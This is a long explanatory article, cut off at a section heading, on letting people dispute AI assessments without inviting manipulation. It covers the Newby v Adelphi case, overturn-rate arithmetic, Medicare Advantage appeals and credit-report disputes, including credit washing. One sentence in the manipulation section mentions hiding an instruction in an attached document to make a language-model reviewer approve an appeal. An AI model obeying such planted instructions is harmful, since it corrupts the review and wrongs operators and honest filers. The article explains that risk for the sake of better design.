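# How to let people dispute AI assessments without inviting manipulation

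## What a dispute about an AI assessment is, and how it can be gamed

An AI assessment is a score, grade, flag or decision that an automated system gives a person or a person's work. Lenders use such systems to rate borrowers, employers to sort job applications, welfare agencies to look for overpayments, exam boards to mark essays, and online platforms to take down posts. Some assessments are wrong, so many operators (the organisations that run the systems) let people dispute them. In a dispute, the scored person asks the operator to check the assessment and change it. People whose scores were right can also dispute them, and some will get a better score than they deserve.

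The court's decision in Orion Newby's case against Adelphi University, a private university in Garden City, New York, sets out nearly every step of a dispute over an AI assessment. In November 2024 Newby, a first-semester student, handed in a history essay. His professor ran it through Turnitin, a commercial program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, and got a score of 100%. The professor gave the essay a zero and reported Newby to the university's academic integrity officer. Newby and the professor disagree about whether he admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant; Newby says he spoke of help from a tutor. Newby denied the charge in writing the same day, citing two other detection programs that had rated the essay human-written. On 3 December the officer found against him, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and told him he could appeal to that same officer. He appealed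 two days later and lost two days after that.

He then sued. In January 2026 the judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The professor had since sent Newby an email that undercut the accusation. The officer had ignored the two detector results and had ruled on the appeal against their own finding, and Newby had not had the adviser that the university's code promised. The court did not decide whether Newby wrote the essay himself. Adelphi had defended Turnitin as reliable and pointed to the professor's ten years of marking. Newby's mother told *Newsday* that the family had spent six figures on legal costs.

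The case illustrates most of the terms used here. Adelphi was the operator, and Newby was the scored person. The dispute channel is the whole procedure for receiving, checking and deciding disputes and applying the result; here it ran from Newby's written denial to the officer's refusal. The officer was the reviewer, a role that an AI system can also fill. Some laws, platforms and universities call a dispute an "appeal". A default rule determines what happens to a disputed assessment when nobody verifies it in time. Adelphi's rule favoured the accuser, at least as the professor explained it to Newby: the system "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". To audit a claim or an assessment is to spend time or money checking whether it is true; here, that might have meant questioning Newby about his essay for an hour.

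The error rate, the share of all assessments that are wrong, is easy to confuse with the overturn rate, the share of decided disputes in which the reviewer changes the assessment. A university that overturns half of its disputed AI findings may have misjudged a few students or many, since most misjudged students may never file a dispute.

### What a dispute can attack

Researchers call the ability to challenge such decisions contestability, but they disagree on what it includes. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework, which listed contestability as a separate principle. Respondents agreed that contestability protects individuals, but left open what people may contest, who may do it, who answers for the outcome and what sort of review should follow. For the review, most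 suggested procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as complaints offices, ombudsmen and courts. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises contestability as "a credible second look". European data protection law grants a right to contest some fully automated decisions, but gives little detail on how.

Someone building a dispute channel has to decide first what people may contest, because that determines what the reviewer needs. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give a useful notation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. The operator holds recorded facts about a person, $x$. A model uses them to estimate the probability, $\hat{p}(x)$, that the person will, say, repay a loan. The bank lends if $\hat{p}(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a cut-off that the bank chose. Each part can be at fault. An entry in $x$ may be false. The estimate may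 be wrong for this person even though every entry is true. Or the bank may have chosen a cut-off, an input or an outcome to predict that it ought not to use.

A person may dispute an AI assessment because it relies on a wrong fact. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a mistyped or outdated record puts her debt too high relative to her income. To resolve a dispute like hers, a reviewer checks the record against its source, corrects it, and reruns the application, without having to judge Aisha as a borrower. The easiest way to find such errors, as Huang and Grote point out, is to show people their own records and ask whether they are right. Few people can find them unprompted, because an applicant knows what she typed into the form but not what the bank took from its databases or from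 public records, which may belong to someone else with the same name. Correcting an error may not change the outcome. If the bank's limit is 40% and Aisha's debt-to-income ratio is corrected from 48% to 45%, she still won't get the mortgage.

**An AI system can get the facts right and still make the wrong judgement.** Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, posted a TikTok video in September 2026 warning about a trend in which people shared sinister images of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools. TikTok removed the video for breaking its rules. According to *Your Own Record Will Not Save You* (Illingworth, 2026), the system had identified the content accurately but decided badly, so proof of what was in the video would only have confirmed what the system had already found. Such a dispute needs a fresh judgement, usually with information that the system never had. Huang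 and Grote give the example of a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassaemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. The model may well be right about 95% of patients, so he has to give a reason to think he is among the other 5%.

Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence. For a student accused of cheating, they suggest drafts, handwritten notes or a document's version history. They prove that an ideal predictor makes no more errors on average, and possibly fewer, when it takes extra evidence into account. In practice, nobody has a model of how much a version history should change the probability that the student cheated, so a reviewer has to weigh it by hand, which takes time.

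Doubt can also come from the model itself. Developers could usually have trained many models that fit the data equally well, and those models sometimes disagree about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose seven of ten equally good models reject an applicant and three approve her. Even if her facts are recorded accurately, either the seven or the three are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. Freiesleben and colleagues count this among the grounds for reversing a decision. It seems a better ground for reviewing one, because the disagreement doesn't show which models are wrong, and in this example most of them agree with the bank's rejection.

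Whoever re-examines a judgement must also be able to reconstruct it. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) points out that this requires the operator to have stored the inputs and the version of the model used at the time, since a system that keeps learning may later behave differently.

**A bad rule.** For four years the Australian government ran an automated system, now known as robo-debt, that matched welfare payments against tax returns and raised debts against recipients. The government sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. Some recipients went to the administrative appeals tribunal and won for reasons that also applied to others, but the government kept running the system. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. Accurate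 records and a wiser reviewer for each case would not have fixed the rule. A complaint about a rule needs to reach someone with the authority to change it, and the remedy has to cover people who never complained.

Ordinary dispute channels seldom reach that far. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, borrow a distinction from Australian administrative law between merits review, which examines whether a decision was right given the facts, law and policy, and judicial review, which examines only whether the process was lawful. They add that individual disputes of any sort may fail to expose system-wide faults, and that finding these is a job for an ombudsman or an auditor. Newby's lawsuit was closer to judicial review. It cleared his record, but the order did not address Adelphi's use of Turnitin on other students.

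### Disputing, recourse and improvement

A dispute is one of several ways to get a better score. Suppose a bank's model refuses three applicants, each of whom it would have approved if their recorded income were $5,000 higher. Ana does earn the extra $5,000, but the bank has an old figure, so she files a dispute. Ben's figure is correct. The bank tells him what he would need to change, which is recourse, and a year later he has a better-paid job, which is improvement because he has changed what the assessment is meant to measure. Carl's figure is also correct, but he sends in a forged payslip. All three files may end up looking the same.

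A dispute claims that a decision was wrong and asks the operator to undo it, whereas recourse assumes the decision was right and looks ahead to the next one. Huang and Grote add that recourse supposes a cooperative relationship, while a dispute is adversarial because the operator may prefer that nobody finds the error. An operator that offers only recourse is therefore telling wrongly scored people to adapt to its mistake. Recourse also does not guarantee that people improve. If a hiring model counts internships, an applicant can raise their score by taking one that teaches them nothing.

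### Three kinds of manipulation

Manipulation means getting a better assessment without deserving it. In a dispute channel, people do this through false evidence, pressure on the reviewer's judgement, or sheer volume and repetition.

Carl's payslip is a simple case of false evidence, but evidence can also mislead when every item in it is genuine. The officer at Adelphi should have considered two detector results. Nothing suggests that Newby's family picked them from a larger set, but a student who had cheated could do that. If ten free detectors each pass an AI-written essay as human one time in five, independently of one another, a cheating student who tries all ten has a 62% chance of finding at least two that clear the essay, and can submit only those two. If the university had named two detectors in advance, the chance of both clearing the essay would be 4%. Real detectors probably make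 some of the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap. Still, the same two results are much weaker evidence when the person who benefits from them chose which results to show.

A person can also game a dispute by swaying the reviewer without changing the facts. For example, a student appealing an essay mark mentions that a scholarship depends on it, and the marker finds two more points. The scholarship may be real, but it has no bearing on the essay. If the reviewer is a language model, the person can hide an instruction to approve the appeal in an attached document.

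People can game a dispute process by filing repeatedly or in large numbers, because reviewers are busy and make mistakes. A shop whose listing a marketplace removed for selling counterfeits can send the same appeal every day until a hurried reviewer restores it. If a reviewer wrongly reverses one correct decision in ten, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed about 41% of the time. Large numbers of disputes can also overwhelm reviewers, so that the default rule decides the outcome. If the default favours the filer, the filers win without anyone reading their disputes. Under a default like Adelphi's, they gain nothing, but honest disputes are delayed. One group that wrote to the Australian government worried that a "flurry of objections" from people with real concerns could hold up decisions and leave those people waiting.

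### Why honest and dishonest users need the same opening

A reviewer can't tell the truth about a person from the file alone. Ana's real payslip and Carl's forged one arrive through the same form, so any step that makes filing easier for Ana also makes it easier for Carl. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes AI tools that could tell benefit claimants who cannot afford a lawyer what evidence would strengthen their case and when the deadlines fall. This would benefit people who mostly go without help, but a liar could use the same advice to choose which document to forge. Huang and Grote accept that the knowledge people need to contest a model also helps them manipulate it, and that people who were already privileged are better placed to do so. Freiesleben and colleagues base their account on the honest case, where a borrower who will repay tries to convince a bank that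 wants to know whether they will, and they leave adversarial settings as an open problem.

Closing the channel would stop Carl's dispute but leave Ana's wrong figure uncorrected. In Texas, school districts asked the state to have human graders rescore tests that a machine had marked. In December 2025, according to the Austin Chronicle, 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores, enough in some cases to lift a school from an F to a D. A higher mark from a human does not prove the machine wrong, and districts had reason to send back the tests they expected to gain on. But without the requests, nobody would have rechecked the scores. Making disputes expensive is a poor compromise if the expense has nothing to do with honesty. The Newbys could spend a six-figure sum on lawyers because they had the money, whoever wrote the essay.

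A designer can make use of the fact that real evidence is easier to produce than fake evidence. An honest student already has the version history on a laptop, whereas a cheat has to fabricate hours of plausible typing. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Setting a low bar for a review and a higher one for overturning the decision lets Ana get a review without conceding anything to Carl.

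People have been trying for some time, in practice and in theory, to allow disputes without inviting manipulation. In credit-report disputes, consumers challenge entries in the files that lenders use to score them, and some of those entries are true. In content-moderation appeals, users ask a platform to reverse its decision on a post or an account, often after an automated system made the initial decision. Strategic classification is the mathematical study of decision rules applied to people who change their data in response to the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of college applicants who retake an admissions test or switch to easier classes to raise their grades.

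## Working out whether a dispute channel makes assessments more accurate

A dispute channel corrects some wrong assessments but also overturns some right ones. Whether it improves accuracy overall depends on how many assessments were initially wrong, who files disputes, and how well the reviewer can tell which assessments are wrong.

### The accuracy condition

Take a system that turns people down for a loan or a benefit and lets them dispute the rejection. Five quantities matter:

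- $e$ is the share of rejections that are wrong. (The error rate is broader, because it also counts wrong approvals.)
- $a_w$ is the share of wrongly rejected people who dispute.
- $a_r$ is the share of rightly rejected people who dispute.
- $s$ is the chance that the reviewer overturns a wrong rejection.
- $f$ is the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one.

As a share of all rejections, the channel corrects $e \cdot a_w \cdot s$ and creates new errors amounting to $(1-e) \cdot a_r \cdot f$. It therefore reduces errors when

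$$e \, a_w \, s > (1-e) \, a_r \, f.$$

This is simple bookkeeping rather than a published result, and the numbers that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose the system rejects 100,000 people and 5% of the rejections are wrong. Of the 5,000 wrongly rejected people, 30% file a dispute, and the reviewer overturns 80% of the disputed rejections, which corrects 1,200 errors. Of the 95,000 rightly rejected people, 4% file a dispute, and the reviewer mistakenly overturns 5% of the disputed rejections, which adds 190 errors. Total errors fall from 5,000 to 3,990. The reviewer overturns 1,390 of the 5,300 disputed rejections, or 26%.

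Now suppose that a free AI tool can write and file a dispute in a minute and advise people on what evidence reviewers find convincing. The share of rightly rejected people who dispute rises to 40%, and the reviewer's chance of wrongly giving in rises to 15%. The channel still corrects 1,200 errors but now adds 5,700, so the total rises from 5,000 to 9,500. The tool would probably also help the wrongly rejected, but even if all of them filed, the reviewer would correct 4,000 rejections and the total would be 6,700, still more than the 5,000 without a channel.

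The extra disputes would make assessments less accurate even without better coaching. With $a_r$ at 40% and $f$ still at 5%, the channel adds 1,900 errors and corrects 1,200. Coaching without the extra disputes would add only 570 errors.

| Case | Disputes | Corrections | New errors | Total errors, before and after | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of rejections wrong | 5,300 | 1,200 | 190 | 5,000 → 3,990 | 26% |
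| Same, with cheap filing and coaching | 39,500 | 1,200 | 5,700 | 5,000 → 9,500 | 17% |
| 1% of rejections wrong | 4,260 | 240 | 198 | 1,000 → 958 | 10% |
| Same, with cheap filing and coaching | 39,900 | 240 | 5,940 | 1,000 → 6,700 | 15% |

The 1% rows show what happens when the operator buys a better scorer and leaves the channel alone. There are fewer wrong rejections to correct and slightly more right ones to spoil, so the channel now removes only 42 errors on balance. It takes about a hundred reviews to remove one error, against five before. Rearranging the condition shows why:

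$$\frac{a_w \, s}{a_r \, f} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

The left side is how many times likelier a wrong rejection is to be overturned than a right one. In the first case it is 120 (24% against 0.2%). The right side is 19 when 5% of rejections are wrong and 99 when 1% are. If the scorer improved until fewer than about 0.8% of its rejections were wrong, the same channel would add more errors than it removed. When filing is easy and people are coached, the left side drops to 4, and the channel reduces errors only if more than a fifth of the rejections are wrong.

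### Weighing the errors and the cost of reviews

So far a wrong rejection counts the same as a wrong acceptance, and often it shouldn't. If a wrong rejection does $w$ times as much harm, the channel reduces harm when

$$w \, e \, a_w \, s > (1-e) \, a_r \, f.$$

In the case with cheap filing and coaching, the channel is worth having if $w$ exceeds 4.75. Cutting off a disabled person's benefit may well be five times as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify, so a benefits agency could reasonably keep a channel that nearly doubles its errors. But if, for a medical certificate, wrongly passing an unfit pilot is ten times as bad as wrongly grounding a fit one, then $w$ is 0.1, and even the channel in the first case does more harm than good. Nobody can estimate $w$ from the data, and an operator that loses money on wrong acceptances but not on wrong rejections has a reason to set it low.

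Reviews also cost money. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives an example in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010) in which a court appeal costs society \$100,000 and a reversal is worth \$250,000. An appeal with a 15% chance of success then has an expected benefit of only \$37,500, so it isn't worth hearing. Shavell suggests letting appellants ask for a \$20,000 preliminary review that shows whether the chance of reversal is really 10% or 90%. On these figures, this review is worth its cost if the appeal starts with a 25% chance of success, but not if it starts with 15%. Dispute reviews are far cheaper than court hearings, but the same calculation applies. However, Shavell assumes that reversals are, on the whole, good, whereas in the case with cheap filing and coaching, 5,700 of the 6,900 reversals are mistakes.

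### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

In the first case the reviewer overturned 26% of disputes, although only 5% of rejections were wrong. When the tool arrived, the overturn rate fell to 17% while total errors more than doubled, from 3,990 to 9,500. A manager watching only the overturn rate would have thought things were improving. The rate depends not only on how accurate the scorer is, but also on who disputes and how, and on how lenient the reviewer is. If only wrongly rejected people disputed, it would be 80% whether the scorer was wrong about 1% of rejections or half of them. The overturn rates that online platforms publish for their appeals should be read with the same caution.

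Medicare Advantage, the part of the US public health programme for older people that private insurers run, offers a large real test. Doctors must ask the insurer for approval before some treatments, which is called prior authorisation, and insurers increasingly use AI in handling these requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

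The 80% overturn rate covers only the denials that were appealed. Those appeals led insurers to change about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, and nobody re-examined the 3.6 million that went unappealed. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong. The overturn rate can't narrow that range. Even the 9% is uncertain because, as KFF notes, an insurer may reverse a denial only because the first request lacked paperwork.

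The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, treat the reversal rate on appeal as an error rate. They allege that UnitedHealth cut off care using nH Predict, an AI tool that estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) puts the tool's error rate at 90%. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported that this number comes from appeals to federal administrative law judges, who reversed about 90% of the denials before them. Patients reach such a judge only if they lose earlier rounds and keep appealing. If 100 of 10,000 denials got that far and the judges reversed 90, the reversals would show that at least 0.9% of the denials were wrong. The tool may still be inaccurate. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage, and according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al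 v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, the judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over internal records about the tool. Those records could provide much better evidence of its accuracy than the appeals do.

To estimate how many denials are wrong, someone has to check a sample that doesn't depend on who appealed. HHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's office of the US health department, drew about 250 denials from one week in June 2019, and its reviewers compared each with Medicare's coverage rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that 33 of the 247 denied requests, or 13%, should have been approved. With so small a sample, the true figure could easily be four points higher or lower. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, objected that plans had approved 95% of requests in 2018. That is true, but the approval rate doesn't measure how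 many denials are wrong. If 5% of requests are denied and 13% of those denials are wrong, insurers wrongly deny fewer than one request in 100, but the relevant figure for a patient who has been denied is still 13%.

Many of the denials overturned on appeal were probably right given the records the insurer had, and the answer changed when a doctor sent in the missing ones. If 13% of the 2024 denials were wrong, as in the audit, and insurers overturned only wrong ones, then patients and doctors must have appealed at least 70% of the wrong denials and under 3% of the right ones, which seems unlikely. The comparison is rough because the audit and appeal figures come from different years.

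The most recent figures allow less analysis. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures aren't evidence that denials jumped and appeals got harder, because they leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and because KFF weighted them by enrolment, which gives more influence to insurers such as UnitedHealth that receive few requests per member and deny a large share of them. The reporting rules also let insurers publish percentages without saying how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% may have upheld every denial or received no appeals.

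In 2024, Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials, while Kaiser overturned 51%. Centene's first decisions may be worse, its reviewers may be more generous, or its paperwork may lead more doctors to make mistakes. KFF mentions proposed laws that would penalise insurers whose denials are overturned on appeal too often. An insurer could comply by wrongly denying fewer requests or by rejecting more appeals.

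High overturn rates are still worth investigating. The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* describes a newer report by the inspector general, which found that insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The inspector general said this raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. That seems like a good reason to audit them, though the 95% figure is not an estimate of how many were wrong.

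### What happens when only one side disputes

An applicant whom a bank wrongly approves has no reason to dispute the decision, so a dispute channel can correct wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances. Every change the reviewer makes, right or wrong, turns a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose the system in the first case also made 5,000 wrong acceptances. After the disputes, it has 3,800 wrong rejections and 5,190 wrong acceptances. If filing is easy and applicants are coached, the wrong acceptances rise to 10,700.

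Letting only one side dispute decisions can also influence the first decision. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an official who wants to avoid being reversed and knows what an appeal costs the people affected. Let $d^*$ be the correct decision, measured as an amount of money, and $c$ the cost of appealing. If both sides can appeal, the official can choose any amount between $d^* - c$ and $d^* + c$ without risking reversal, because an error smaller than $c$ isn't worth appealing. If only the claimant can appeal, the official can safely choose any amount from $d^* - c$ upward. For a claimant who deserves \$500 and faces a \$40 cost of appeal, the first range runs from \$460 to \$540, while the second starts at \$460 and has no upper limit. Shavell gives Social Security benefits as an example of one-sided appeals.

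Having its decisions reversed doesn't affect an automated scorer, but it may influence the people who set the cut-off. An operator that suddenly faces 39,500 disputes instead of 5,300 can reduce the load by rejecting fewer people, and the people it wrongly accepts won't complain.

Appeals make Medicare Advantage decisions slightly more lenient. If all 380,000 denials overturned in 2024 had become full approvals, the share of requests approved would have risen from about 92% to 93%. Insurers' initial decisions show no sign of becoming more lenient, even though more than eight in ten appeals have succeeded every year since 2019. Insurers denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. That makes sense, because an insurer pays for every treatment it approves, and patients and doctors appeal few denials. The effect could be stronger where wrong acceptances do the operator little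 harm, as when a platform decides whether to leave a post up.

Fear of reversal may affect how insurers treat the appeals themselves. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two insurance programmes that KFF studied have no such step. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that the automatic review explains part of the difference. This is plausible but unproven, because the programmes serve different patients under different rules.

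An operator can check whether its assessments are too lenient by reviewing a random sample of the favourable ones. Shavell compares random checks with appeals and finds that either can be better. Random checks cost money every time, whereas appeals, which Shavell calls "monitoring from below by an informed party", use what the affected person already knows. But no informed party has a reason to report a wrong approval, so random checks are the main way to find one.

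### Shavell's model of appeals, and where it breaks down

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) makes the strongest theoretical case for letting people dispute assessments. People often know whether a decision about them was wrong. If a reviewer is more likely to overturn wrong decisions than right ones, a wronged person expects to gain more from appealing than someone who was judged correctly. If the cost of appealing falls between those two expected gains, only wronged people will appeal.

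Using the numbers from the first case, suppose an overturned rejection is worth \$1,000 to the person. A wrongly rejected person has an 80% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth \$800 to them. A rightly rejected person has a 5% chance, so it is worth \$50. If disputing costs between \$50 and \$800, all 5,000 wrongly rejected people file and nobody else does. The reviewer corrects 4,000 of the 5,000 errors and creates none, and the operator spends extra effort on only 5,000 of the 100,000 cases. Shavell (1996) shows in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* that if disputing is so cheap that everyone files, some fee will always lead only the wrongly rejected to file, and if it is so expensive that nobody files, some subsidy will.

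Shavell was replying to Edward Schwartz, who had criticised the assumption that judges ignore what the decision to appeal reveals about a case. If only wronged people appeal, a judge can infer that every appellant deserves to win and stop reading the files. But if every appeal succeeds, everyone will appeal. Shavell argued that judges don't reason this way, and that a judge who cited the mere fact of an appeal as a ground for reversal would look improper. This defence is reasonable for courts but weaker for a dispute channel with an AI reviewer, because a model trained on past disputes in which most people won could learn to favour whoever files.

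In Shavell's model, only wronged parties appeal, but Shavell's own figures suggest that this often isn't true even in court. Shavell (2010) reports that about three-quarters of US appeals fail, which is unlikely if only wronged parties appeal, unless the appeal courts miss most errors. Other parties appeal partly because they don't have to pay the court's costs or the other side's. Medicare Advantage looks closer to the model, since most appeals there succeed. A doctor who knows the patient usually has a view on whether the treatment is necessary, and has to spend working time to appeal.

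Mass automated scoring lacks most of these advantages. A job applicant rejected by a hiring model may have no idea whether the model was right. The cost of disputing also varies from person to person, which Shavell acknowledged as a complication. If a wrongly rejected pensioner needs \$900 worth of time and help to file, and a rightly rejected applicant with an AI tool needs \$2, no single fee will bring in the pensioner and keep out the applicant. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) finds a related problem in the courts. When the losing party decides whether to appeal, an unbiased judge who strongly dislikes being reversed will tend to favour the side with more resources.

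Nor are the reviewer's chances of error fixed. Coaching raised $f$ from 5% to 15% in the example above, which triples what a dishonest appeal is worth, from \$50 to \$150. The cost of disputing has to rise with it to keep those people out, and every increase also deters some of the people the channel exists for. (A later section deals with fees and who they deter.)

Allowing appeals can also make first decisions less accurate. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, model trial judges who care about their reputation and about whether the final verdict is right. Those who fear reversal work harder once appeals exist, but those who care about the verdict may work less because the appeal court will catch some of their mistakes. Appeals can therefore increase or reduce errors overall. Similarly, an operator might release a cheaper,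 less accurate scorer because people can dispute the results. In the first case, where 30% of the wrongly rejected dispute and 80% of those succeed, the channel would correct fewer than a quarter of the extra errors.

Appellants in Shavell's model also challenge errors one at a time, but an automated system can repeat the same error thousands of times. HHS OIG traced some of the wrong Medicare Advantage denials to insurers' use of clinical criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules. As with robo-debt, winning an appeal against such a denial doesn't remove the criterion that caused it.

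## Credit-report disputes: the procedure, its results and its abuse

People in the United States have had a legal right to dispute their credit reports since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Three companies known as credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on about 200 million people. Some 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other organisations supply the entries, and scoring models use them to predict whether a person will repay. The Act lets a person dispute an entry, such as a late payment, but not the score that a model computes from it or the cut-off that a bank applies. These are therefore disputes about facts, which ought to be the easiest kind to settle. (A later section covers disputes over AI hiring scores under the same Act.)

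### What happens after someone files

Suppose a credit bureau's file on Dora shows an unpaid card debt of \$4,000 that she paid off last year, and she writes to the bureau to dispute it. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives the bureau five business days from receiving her letter to notify the card company and pass on everything relevant that she sent. The bureau must also carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation", free of charge, within 30 days of receiving the letter. If Dora sends more relevant information during that time, the bureau can take up to 15 days longer.

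If the card company confirms the debt, the entry stays. If the company admits a mistake, the bureau must correct or delete the entry. It must do the same if nobody can verify the debt, even though the debt may be real. Unlike Adelphi's, this default rule favours the person who disputes. The same rule applied before 1996, but the law then gave bureaus "a reasonable period of time" to investigate. The limit is now 30 days, so a true entry can be deleted because the lender answered late.

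The bureau must send Dora the result and a fresh copy of her report within five business days. If she loses, she can add a short statement to her file, and later reports must include it or a summary of it. If she wins, she can have the bureau notify lenders who saw the old entry in the past six months, and employers who saw it in the past two years, of the change. The bureau can restore the entry only if the card company certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then notify Dora in writing.

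Two exceptions affect how easily people can game the procedure. A bureau may stop investigating if it reasonably decides that a dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for example because the person sent too little information to check. It must give its reasons within five business days and say what information is missing, so an honest person can try again. A bureau also doesn't have to notify the lender of a dispute if it deletes the entry within three business days, although it must phone the consumer and send a new report. The easiest way to close a dispute can therefore be to delete the entry without checking whether it was true.

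The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, advises people to contact both the credit bureau and the lender as the usual way to fix an error (*How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*). Lenders must also investigate disputes that people send them directly.

### Who checks the debt

The Act makes the credit bureau the reviewer, but in practice the lender often decides. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*, a bureau does little more than upload the dispute, send the lender a two- or three-digit code, and accept whatever the lender replies. The Center represents low-income consumers and is a long-standing critic of the bureaus, but the bureaus' staffing makes its description plausible. The newsroom ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million entries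 in 2021. If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per entry. TransUnion says it has since hired more people. The bureaus' trade association told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, that by the end of 2013 its members had changed their shared system so that lenders receive the documents people attach and have to look at them.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found that documents don't always help. Her credit score fell by about 85 points because of a \$240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she had sent. In December 2025 she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager saying she didn't owe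 the money. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it believed the dispute hadn't come from her. She sued all three bureaus the following month.

The default rule applies when a lender doesn't reply or can't find its records. It didn't help Sheppard because the bureaus did get an answer. Errors therefore stay on file when a lender carelessly confirms every debt, and a lender that checks carefully can lose true records if it misses the deadline.

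Some federal courts have weakened the rule further by excusing bureaus when a dispute is "legal" or when the error isn't "objective and verifiable". In a Florida case that the National Consumer Law Center describes, a thief had pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud, yet the bureau and the card lender kept the debt on the victim's report, and the court cleared them. The courts have a point, since a clerk with 30 seconds can't decide whether a contract binds somebody, but the Act already requires a bureau to remove or correct an entry it can't verify.

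The same rule attracts people whose debts are real. If a lender fails to answer 5% of disputes in time, someone who disputes one valid debt every month has a 46% chance of getting it deleted within a year, provided that each attempt is independent and the bureau never calls the disputes frivolous. Filing in bulk also makes late answers more likely. Businesses known as credit-repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries, and some challenge accurate ones. (The next section covers European dispute bodies, which also decide some cases by default.)

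### Credit washing

Credit washing means removing a valid debt from a credit report by falsely claiming that an identity thief ran it up. It exploits a procedure that is separate from the 30-day reinvestigation and much faster. Someone who claims identity theft sends the bureau proof of identity, a copy of an identity-theft report, a list of the disputed entries, and a statement that they had nothing to do with those transactions. Under the U.S. Code, the bureau must then block the entries within four business days, so that lenders no longer see them.

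In an ordinary dispute, the bureau investigates before it changes the file, but it has to block information without waiting for the lender's answer, though it must notify the lender of the claim. The bureau can refuse a block, or undo one later, if it reasonably determines that the person misrepresented something material or received goods, services or money from the transaction. The lender may well have evidence against the claim, such as two years of card payments from the claimant's own bank account, but is unlikely to produce it in four days.

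The privacy professionals' association IAPP describes how repeat credit washers use the identity-theft block. A borrower stops paying a card, claims identity theft, waits for the score to recover, and takes out new credit at another bank. Once that credit is used up, the borrower makes the same claim again. Washers often phone the bank to ask for a higher limit, and spend all of the new credit within weeks. The block hides the old debt from the next lender but doesn't cancel it.

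The association traces the growth of the practice to 2017, when the FTC stopped requiring a police report with each identity-theft claim. This is plausible, since the dates appear to match and lying to the police is riskier than lying on a form. But the evidence on scale is thin. Some lenders reported close to 1,000 disputes a month about overdue accounts, a figure that would include honest ones, and the association's account is sympathetic to lenders. The association also makes the fair point that real victims of identity theft have to wait behind the false claims.

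Tougher identity checks have already shut out people who seem honest. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), in comments to the CFPB, cites a court case in which TransUnion refused a woman's request for a block because of a small discrepancy in her address, even though she had sent her Social Security card, a state learner's permit and a utility bill.

In October 2026 TransUnion began selling lenders a score for the risk of credit washing (McConvey, 2026, *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*). This score could provide the later check that the four-day block needs, but it is a new assessment that can be wrong. A real victim with a dozen fraudulent accounts has good reason to dispute them all at once, which may look like credit washing.

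### The FTC's study of credit reports

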